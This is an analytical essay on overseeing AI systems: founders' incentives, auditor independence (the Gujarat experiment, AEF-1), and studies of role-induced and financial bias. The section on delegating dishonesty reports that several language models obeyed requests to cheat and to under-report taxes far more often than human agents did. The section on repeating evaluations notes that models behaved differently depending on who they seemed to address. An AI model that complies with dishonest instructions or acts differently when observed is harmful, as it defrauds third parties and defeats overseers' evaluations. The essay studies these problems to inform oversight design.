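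Appointing an overseer may make other people less careful, and only evidence can show whether that loss outweighs the care she adds. This probably depends on whether she approves their work or makes them examine it.

### What the founders of AI companies say

Founders of AI companies argue publicly that a developer's own choices largely determine how dangerous a model is, so safety is part of the company's technical and commercial strategy. On this view, the people who understand the models and set the strategy should also decide how to make the models safe. Founders seldom argue in public that outsiders should have no say over safety.

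Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on why he and his colleagues left OpenAI. He said they were betting on building larger models with a focus on safety, and wanted an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions with that bet in mind.

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully they train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A compliance department that first sees a finished model can't change how the company trained it.

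Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast his company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

Amodei can point to times when he held back. *Inside Anthropic* (Perrigo) reports that in the summer of 2022 he chose not to release the first version of Claude, although he knew it could bring fame and fortune to a start-up of about 50 people. In November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main purpose was to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend), and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the announcement came less than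 two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

These decisions show that a founder with a large stake can give up revenue or time for safety, but they don't show how often founders hold back when they should, because outsiders rarely hear about the doubts a founder dismissed. Mowshowitz (2026), who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it sets it back in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

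Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the company's policy of matching precautions to a model's measured abilities aligned commercial incentives with safety goals. He said the policy put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because unfinished safety work could hold up the business. That pressure helps to get safeguards built, but it also gives the people who assess the safeguards a reason to find them adequate. This is why Schuett argued for an independent auditor.

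The founders don't claim that their judgement is enough. Fortune (2025) quotes Amodei saying Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and reports that he is uncomfortable with AI companies regulating themselves. He wants laws that require testing and auditing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose safety standards for the whole industry. These statements support giving founders a large part in safety decisions, but offer little support for leaving them unchecked.

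### Who loses most when a system fails

Buffett fit his own rule unusually well. He had 98% of his wealth in Berkshire's shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Buffett*, so a disaster there would have ruined him too. He knew that other chief executives had less to lose. In most of the big financial failures of the crisis, he wrote, shareholders lost at least 90% of the value of their holdings, while the chief executives and directors still lived "in grand style". He wanted them to face heavy penalties that neither the company nor an insurer could reimburse. His case for leaving risk control with the chief executive therefore depends on penalties that, by his own account, were largely missing.

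Even an owner who would lose everything may bear only a small part of the harm. Suppose a founder's entire wealth is her company, worth 5 million, and its AI tool does 50 million of damage to other people. If the law limits her loss to the value of the company, she loses more than anyone else in the firm but bears only a tenth of the harm. People who say the owner has the most to lose are comparing her with her employees, but for safety her loss should be compared with those of the patients, borrowers or job applicants the system can hurt.

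Much of the harm that the largest AI companies could cause would fall on people with no connection to the business. Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, reports Altman's view that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them. He may be right about the balance for society, but the victims of a scam bear the losses while OpenAI's investors share in the revenue from the model the scammer used.

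Liability law can make the company pay for some of this harm. Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave existing liability rules in place, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. An owner would then bear more of the loss when victims can prove that the company was careless. Studies of ownership and liability could test whether larger personal losses make owners more careful. An owner's stake gives her a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would bankrupt the company, but much less reason to prevent harm that the company could easily survive.

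## The case for outside oversight, and the problem of who pays for it

A risk officer with no bonus and a founder who owns the whole company both lose their income if the company fails. Supporters of outside oversight conclude that everyone inside a firm shares its interest in selling the product, whoever they report to. On this view, effective oversight needs auditors, evaluators or regulators who will still have work if the system is withdrawn.

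The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration makes a moderate version of this case. Its *Independent Evaluations* concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough, because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also says that pressure to open up to outsiders may make firms examine themselves less rigorously. A safety team has a reason to leave its worst suspicions out of a report that it expects outsiders to read.

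The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI companies, describes outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Under this approach, developers decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply, so a company can invite them only for the releases it is confident about.

The main difficulty is that the firm usually chooses and pays the outsider. Suppose an auditor in the earlier model has no share of the profit and bears a hundredth of the harm through damage to her reputation. If reporting a fault would cost her 5,000 in future fees, she reports it only if she thinks a fault is more than 50% likely. The threshold was 52% for the employee who risked losing the same sum, so hiring an outsider improves oversight by almost nothing.

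### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, because inspections by the state regulator seemed to be failing. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

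The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove those that filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

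Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the rules for some plants. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
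- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

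The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated the measurements at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below it, presumably because a plant that looked very clean would have attracted attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Measured against the back-checks, auditors in the new system also reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than auditors in the old one. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely readings vary.)

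In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from using better auditors. In Gujarat, at least, changing who hired and paid auditors made a large difference, although some psychologists have argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

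A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and could have a plant's electricity cut off, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report. The audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

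The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can offset the effect of a higher fee with a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and back-checks achieve little if plants can still pick an auditor known for leniency. They also have some nonrandomized evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year improved reports further. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system, so the new rules did not clearly help with plants that ignored the scheme.

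Paying auditors for accuracy also deals with a problem in the earlier model, where an overseer with no share of the profit stopped the system at the slightest doubt. An auditor whose pay depends on matching a second measurement gains nothing by exaggerating.

### Borrowers and investors as paymasters

A simpler remedy would be to have the people who rely on a report pay for it. Credit ratings offer a test. Rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Most large agencies charge the company, while a few charge investors.

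*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the corporate bond ratings of three issuer-paid agencies with those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Among the issuer-paid agencies, Standard & Poor's was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. But Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several grades at once.

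Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's, which issuers pay, recognised default risk more slowly and ranked borrowers less accurately than Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay, though Moody's ratings were steadier. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, found a larger gap between issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if fees influence ratings.

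These agencies differ in size, methods and data as well as in who pays them, and they were not randomly assigned to borrowers, so the comparisons are much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. They still make it hard to believe that changing who pays is enough by itself, because a badly run agency can be wrong even without pressure from its clients.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that investors who pay for ratings may also want ones that favor their positions. Someone who owns a bond gains from a high rating, and someone who has bet against it gains from a low one. Customers who pay for AI audits could behave similarly. For example, a hospital group that has already bought forty AI tools may not want to learn that half of them are unsafe.

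### A promise of independent assessors

Outside assessment of AI became much more prominent in 2026. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory.

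Later that month, the White House released an accord under which leading developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

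Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Fortune discloses her interest in the outcome: her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, and tighter entry rules would probably bring it customers. Anyone can check her point about the missing definitions against the text of the accord, but her remedy deserves more caution. Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent and follows proper procedures. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient accredited firm, and the regulator had certified all the Gujarat auditors.

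### AEF-1 and its critics

Evaluators have written their own definition of independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations. Its members include the nonprofits Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, and METR, which assesses dangerous capabilities in advanced models. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist for outside evaluations, on 4 December 2025. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says the standard covers independence, access and transparency.

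AEF-1 forbids the developer from controlling the evaluator and relies on disclosure for many other conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the wording. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, and the evaluator must disclose any shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator.

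The AI Evaluator Forum added to this in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed. The signatories want every leading AI company to admit several evaluation organisations. They say a company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find. They want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, to be able to speak directly to the board, and to be free to publish their findings after a limited period for redactions. Evaluators should also be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. The signatories cite AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and acknowledge that far more work is needed.

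These conditions still let the company choose its evaluators. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings, a developer that dislikes them can decline to invite the evaluator back.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. He gives a hypothetical example in which a company's founder gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father's charity funds the group, and the siblings had asked their father to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there. The founder also worries that he would get no more invitations if his report were critical. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

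Bak-Coleman's best-documented objection concerns employment. The checklist covers only work done at the same time as the evaluation, so it misses jobs that ended shortly before it and offers that come shortly after. The journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman reports that one person on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, although the checklist answer about simultaneous employment was "No". He cites METR's own disclosures, so METR had told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not require it. Another researcher had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but the checklist for that report did not mention his earlier job.

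Donors are harder to deal with. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a network in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He says AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He asks whether anyone would trust a group that assessed oil companies if its money came from charities funded by the oil companies' investors.

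Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for future access. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied most of the evidence and could edit the summary before METR approved it. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies, METR says it tried not to invite safety comparisons between them. METR stands by its conclusions. A safety comparison would help a customer choosing between two developers, but an evaluator that needs both developers to cooperate has a reason not to offer one.

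Bak-Coleman says people involved in the forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second. He expects defenders to say that some donors have moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions because the public has to be able to trust it. METR's own policy has a broader test than the checklist, based on whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

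He shows that the ties exist, but he doesn't test whether evaluators with such ties write softer reports. The Gujarat researchers could test for a similar effect because they had a second set of measurements. In a comparable study of AI, another team would repeat an evaluator's work without warning and look for differences that favour the company.

### What the remedies cost

Each remedy for the paid outsider removes a different pressure, and most of them make it harder to get either access or expertise.

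| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in access | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The developer must show its secrets to people it did not choose | The draw may produce the wrong specialist |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on one client's payments | Little, but the pool can't make a developer open its doors | The fee must be high enough to attract scarce experts |
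| Rotation | Long dependence and friendships | Each new team has to gain access again | Knowledge of the system leaves with the old team |
| Bans on financial interests | Gains from the company's success | Little | Many people who know the systems best become ineligible |
| Public inspectors | Payment by the company | Little, if the law gives them a right of entry | The state must compete with the industry for staff |

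Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified firms could all measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, and an expert on biological weapons can't stand in for one on cyberattacks. A lottery would have to be held within each specialism, among people who had already passed security checks. If only two groups qualified, a developer could easily guess which one would be assigned.

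A second team could also check a random selection of results, but repeating an AI evaluation is harder than repeating a pollution reading. Krywko reports that Transluce found models behaved somewhat differently depending on who they appeared to be talking to, although the effects were small on average. Two honest teams could therefore get different results. Developers would need to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team tested, and the second team would need the first team's methods and records.

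Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Companies can supply the money without harming evaluators' independence, as long as they don't decide who receives it. If the Forum, their industry body, chose the evaluators, those evaluators would have to please several companies instead of one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to handle accreditation and funding. That body would avoid this problem if the companies did not control it.

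Rotating auditors looks like a weak safeguard on the Gujarat evidence, since auditors filed false reports while the three-year limit was in force. An auditor who must leave one client needs another, and a reputation for leniency helps her find one. Rotation is more useful for keeping auditors from becoming friends with the staff they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge join the staff for Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticise them. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and learning whom to ask takes time. Rotating individual auditors while keeping the same auditing organisation would preserve some of that knowledge.

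A strict ban on financial interests would exclude many of the most capable evaluators. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with that experience have often worked for AI companies and received shares in them. Requiring evaluators to sell their shares and then wait before starting would exclude fewer people than a lifetime ban. The same rule could forbid job negotiations during an evaluation and for some time afterwards. For people with weaker ties, Bak-Coleman points to American cardiology panels, whose members may discuss a recommendation that affects a competing product but may not vote on it.

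Public inspectors come closest to removing the company's influence over both money and access. Bak-Coleman compares the idea of embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the government, and a plant can't send them away after a bad report. They may still grow friendly with the staff or hope for a job in the industry. A regulator can also have too few people for its task. Gujarat's was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the court turned to private auditors because public inspection seemed to have failed. In the reform that worked there, private firms took most of the measurements, college engineers checked a fifth of them, and the regulator kept the power to punish.

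## Whether a financial stake distorts honest judgement

A conscientious founder may think she can ignore her financial stake when she judges whether her AI system is safe, and so doesn't need to pay for separate risk officers or outside auditors. Researchers have put students, auditors and loan officers in similar positions to test whether people can ignore such a stake.

An overseer with a financial stake might find a fault and conceal it. Or she might read the evidence in the way that suits her and sincerely conclude that the system is fine, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In the stopping model, an overseer who conceals a fault ignores her own estimate of its probability, while one who engages in motivated reasoning arrives at an estimate that is too low.

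Fines and criminal penalties can deter people who know they are lying, but have much less effect on people who think they are telling the truth. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that many accountants in the American audit scandals thought they were telling the truth. Their theory of "moral seduction" holds that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

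### Two readings of the same lawsuit

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, with several colleagues, ran the best-known experiments on whether a financial stake distorts judgement. They gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of material from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed how much a real judge had awarded, and earned a reward if the guess was close to the actual $30,560. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree a settlement. Both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied.

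Both students knew that they had identical papers. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that the motorcyclists' guesses in the early experiments were still, on average, almost twice as high as the drivers'. In their own experiment with business students, the average gap was about $21,800 in the 26 pairs who received no special help, and nine of those pairs failed to settle. These guesses are hard to explain as lies, because a student who guessed dishonestly stood to lose the reward.

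*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture notes (Autor, 2006), describes another version of the experiment, which tested when the bias arises. Some students learned which side they were on before they read the papers, and others only after they had read them and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them later. This suggests that the role changed how they read the evidence, because the order would not matter if people simply argued for whichever side they were given.

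Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this version in a computer laboratory. Telling participants their role early again reduced settlements, apparently because they gave more weight to legal arguments that favoured them. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They call the replication a success, which seems generous. The original study probably overestimated the effect.

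Babcock and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They asked 23 more pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing. The average gap fell to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

### Taking a side without being paid for it

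Money may not be necessary for this kind of bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 law students. Groups of three simulated a US Supreme Court argument in a real insider-trading case, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as the judge. Most had received their roles at random less than an hour earlier. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had argued for the defendant.

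In two of the six classes, half of the students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it made no detectable difference. By then the students had nothing to gain from either answer, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". He also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. A founder may be right to believe that she is among the unbiased, but she has no good way to check.

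*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) directly compared the effects of role and pay. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, an adviser to the buyer and an adviser to the seller. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave the researchers a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure.

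The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. On average, the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'.

The researchers also varied how they paid the advisers. Some received a fixed $9, some received a share of their client's gain, and some could hope for further business from the client. The method of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a follow-up experiment every adviser received the fixed fee, and the sellers' advisers still gave valuations about $5 million higher than the buyers' advisers did.

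This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, since only a few dollars were at stake and each combination of role and payment had about nine advisers. It is better evidence that people can become biased without a financial incentive. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some advisers may have wanted their private answers to match what they had just told their clients. But a product head who has spent a year defending her system in meetings has the same reason to stay consistent.

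If the role itself is enough to cause bias, a company can't solve the problem by taking away the product head's bonus, because she would still spend her working days arguing for the product. The conflict-of-interest test for data protection officers, which is based on a person's duties rather than pay, is better suited to this danger than a ban on owning shares.

### Loan officers

Lending provides evidence from experienced staff making decisions about real money. A loan officer's work is also fairly similar to an AI overseer's, because both decide whether something risky should go ahead, and the damage from a wrong approval appears only later.

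In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank began to pay some loan officers by the volume of loans they made. These officers looked for new customers, as the bank wanted. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. The default rate rose by 24%, so a rate of 4%, for example, would have become about 5%. Together, the increases in the number of loans and the default rate imply about 62% more failed loans.

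The approved borrowers looked no riskier on paper than before, so someone who checked only the files would have found nothing wrong. But the officers now gave more weight to hard information, such as the figures in an application, and neglected soft information, such as their own impressions of the borrower. A model for predicting which loans would default also stopped working. Someone overseeing an AI system who is paid by the number of releases might similarly keep checking every test score but stop asking engineers what worries them.

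The study can't show whether the officers sincerely believed the extra loans were sound. Some may have known they were approving bad ones. The new pay also brought in new applicants, who may have been riskier in ways that don't appear on any form, so some of the extra defaults may be due to them rather than to worse judgement.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, avoided that last problem by having officers assess the same small-business loans under three pay schemes. The participants were commercial bank loan officers in an emerging market, many with years of experience. One scheme rewarded officers for every loan they made, a second paid a modest reward only if the loan performed, and a third paid a larger reward for good loans and penalised officers for defaults.

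Loan officers under the strictest pay scheme examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Delaying their pay or protecting them from losses weakened this effect. Officers under permissive pay schemes also rated the same loans as significantly less risky. Optimistic or overconfident officers responded to the money no differently from others, which suggests that choosing a cautious person for the job would not solve the problem.

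In the two lending studies, the risk ratings are the closest measure of what loan officers believe. But an officer who wants to approve a loan has a reason to record a low risk even if she thinks the risk is higher. The studies therefore provide good evidence that pay affects decisions, and weaker evidence that it affects beliefs.

### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. For example, a product head tells the board that her bonus depends on the launch, and the board allows for that when it hears her advice. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators, also relies on disclosure for many conflicts.

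In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest in their experiments. People who learned of an adviser's conflict generally did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers felt they had given fair warning, which seemed to make exaggeration more acceptable, and they had a reason to exaggerate further because they expected listeners to discount what they said.

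The two problems can combine, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a product head believes her system has a 10% chance of a serious fault. If she doesn't disclose her bonus, she tells the board 8%, and the board believes her. If she does disclose it, she says 4%, expecting the board to raise her figure, and the board raises it to 6%. The board then knows about her bonus but has a less accurate estimate of the risk.

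Later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) supported both explanations of the advisers' behaviour. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) tested whether reputation restrains advisers. Participants informed clients about the value of jars of coins, and had both a reason to make one jar seem more valuable and a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An internal AI overseer usually has no competitor, because the board hears from only one product head about each product.

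Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In a review of the conflicting evidence, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm outside the laboratory. But they argue that many of the favourable experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, where bias is often unintentional, a patient who learns of her doctor's financial interest may have no idea how much to discount the advice. A board has the same difficulty with a sincere and enthusiastic founder. It should still know about her stake, but the information is most useful if the board gets a second opinion instead of trying to discount hers.

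### Leaving the dishonesty to a machine

AI may offer people a third way to deal with an awkward duty, between lying and self-deception. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a simple game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Each participant privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every spot she reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

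In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | What cheating involved | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| She reported the rolls herself | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| She wrote rules for the machine | Stating which false number to report for each roll | About 75% |
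| She chose examples to train the machine | Picking a set in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
| She set a goal for the machine | Turning a dial from accuracy towards profit | About 15% |

People cheated more when the instruction was less explicit. A participant might have turned the dial slightly towards profit without thinking of it as cheating, but the main findings were the same when the researchers compared the reported rolls themselves. In a second study of 801 people, delegation was voluntary. About half chose to delegate, and their honesty varied in almost the same way.

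Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "report a six when I roll a two" can't avoid knowing that she asked for a lie, but if she only asks for more profit, she can leave the method to the machine. The founder of a lending company can do the same by telling her developers to make an AI system approve as many profitable loans as possible. She never has to tell anyone to ignore a borrower's debts, and she may prefer not to find out whether the system does.

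The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for more of it from the model than from the human. When asked to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. But most human agents refused, even though refusing cost them money.

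In a similar experiment on tax, participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a 35% levy that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of the requests to cheat fully. Across both tasks, the human agents obeyed between 25% and 40% of these requests.

Warnings against dishonesty generally reduced the models' compliance. The most effective warning forbade the specific form of cheating and came directly after the participant's own instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. How people chose their instructions does not depend on the model, so that result is more lasting.

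Participants in these studies gave a machine a task but did not oversee it afterwards, so the results apply to overseers only indirectly. The results do suggest that a founder who also sets her system's goals should have to approve specific rules in writing. They also suggest that companies may lose a safeguard when they automate, because employees sometimes refuse improper orders from the person who profits, whereas a compliant model would carry them out.

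### Students, small sums and professional norms

Most of this evidence comes from people with little experience and almost nothing at stake. Autor's notes give both as reasons to doubt the lawsuit experiments, along with the possibility that participants guessed what the researchers wanted. This possibility applies especially to the exercise in which participants listed weaknesses in their own case, because the instructions explained that people tend to overestimate their case.

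Tests on professionals mostly find the same bias, although the effects can be smaller. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the largest American firms. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of its accounts, and the others approved 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had only imagined a client and knew from the consent form that the study concerned bias.

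Lawyers and law students are also prone to overconfidence when they represent a client, according to Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students at twelve American schools. Spamann cites a study of practising lawyers whose predictions favoured their own side in cases they were working on. However, those lawyers may have chosen clients whose cases they already believed in. Similarly, many founders start a company because they think its product is good, and they might judge it favourably even if they owned no shares.

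*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found self-serving views of what was fair. The study was not an experiment, and the negotiators had a reason to say whatever helped their side. Carnegie Mellon University reports that research there by Loewenstein and his colleagues also found motivated bias among doctors and financial planners when they judged rules on conflicts of interest. Loewenstein concluded that professions should help to write such rules, but not on their own.

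A larger financial stake gives a founder a stronger reason to see her product favourably, but also a stronger reason to judge it correctly. The loan officer studies suggest that the effect depends on the terms of the pay. Loan officers made worse decisions when they were rewarded for volume, and better ones when they were rewarded and penalised according to whether loans were repaid.

Professional norms and the fear of punishment are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. No participant in the valuation experiments could go to prison for fraud, which Moore and colleagues call perhaps the most serious limit on their findings. They doubt that legal threats would fully correct the bias, because punishment is distant and uncertain while a client's wishes are immediate. The auditors' false readings in Gujarat suggest that deliberate concealment happens among professionals too.

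The evidence is strong enough to conclude that good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard. It is much less clear how biased an experienced AI overseer would be, or how much of that bias would come from her financial stake rather than her job. Asking her to write out the case for stopping the system before she approves it would be easy, but it would help only if she was trying to be honest.

### An experiment on AI overseers

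A better test would recruit people who already oversee AI systems, such as product heads, compliance officers and doctors. Each would receive test results, complaints and logs for several systems and decide which to stop. The researchers would plant faults in some of the systems, using copies that no customer relied on, so they would know which ones were faulty.

They would then vary three things at random. Some overseers would earn a substantial bonus, perhaps a week's pay, for every system that stayed in use. Some would first spend a day improving the system and presenting it to customers, so that they took its side without any financial stake. Of those offered a bonus, some would learn about it before reading the evidence and the rest afterwards.

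The researchers would record each overseer's decision, which documents she opened, and her private estimate of the chance of a fault, and would reward her for the estimate's accuracy. If the true effect were as small as the difference among Moore's auditors, they would need about 450 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

If the bonus changed the decisions but not the private estimates, the main problem would be concealment, and it would make sense to use penalties and surprise checks. If it lowered the estimates only when people knew about the bonus before reading, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger, and somebody without a stake would need to assess the evidence. If a day spent promoting the system lowered the estimates as much as the bonus did, removing the overseer's shares would achieve little unless the company also moved her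 out of the product team.

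## Whether an independent risk officer lowers risk

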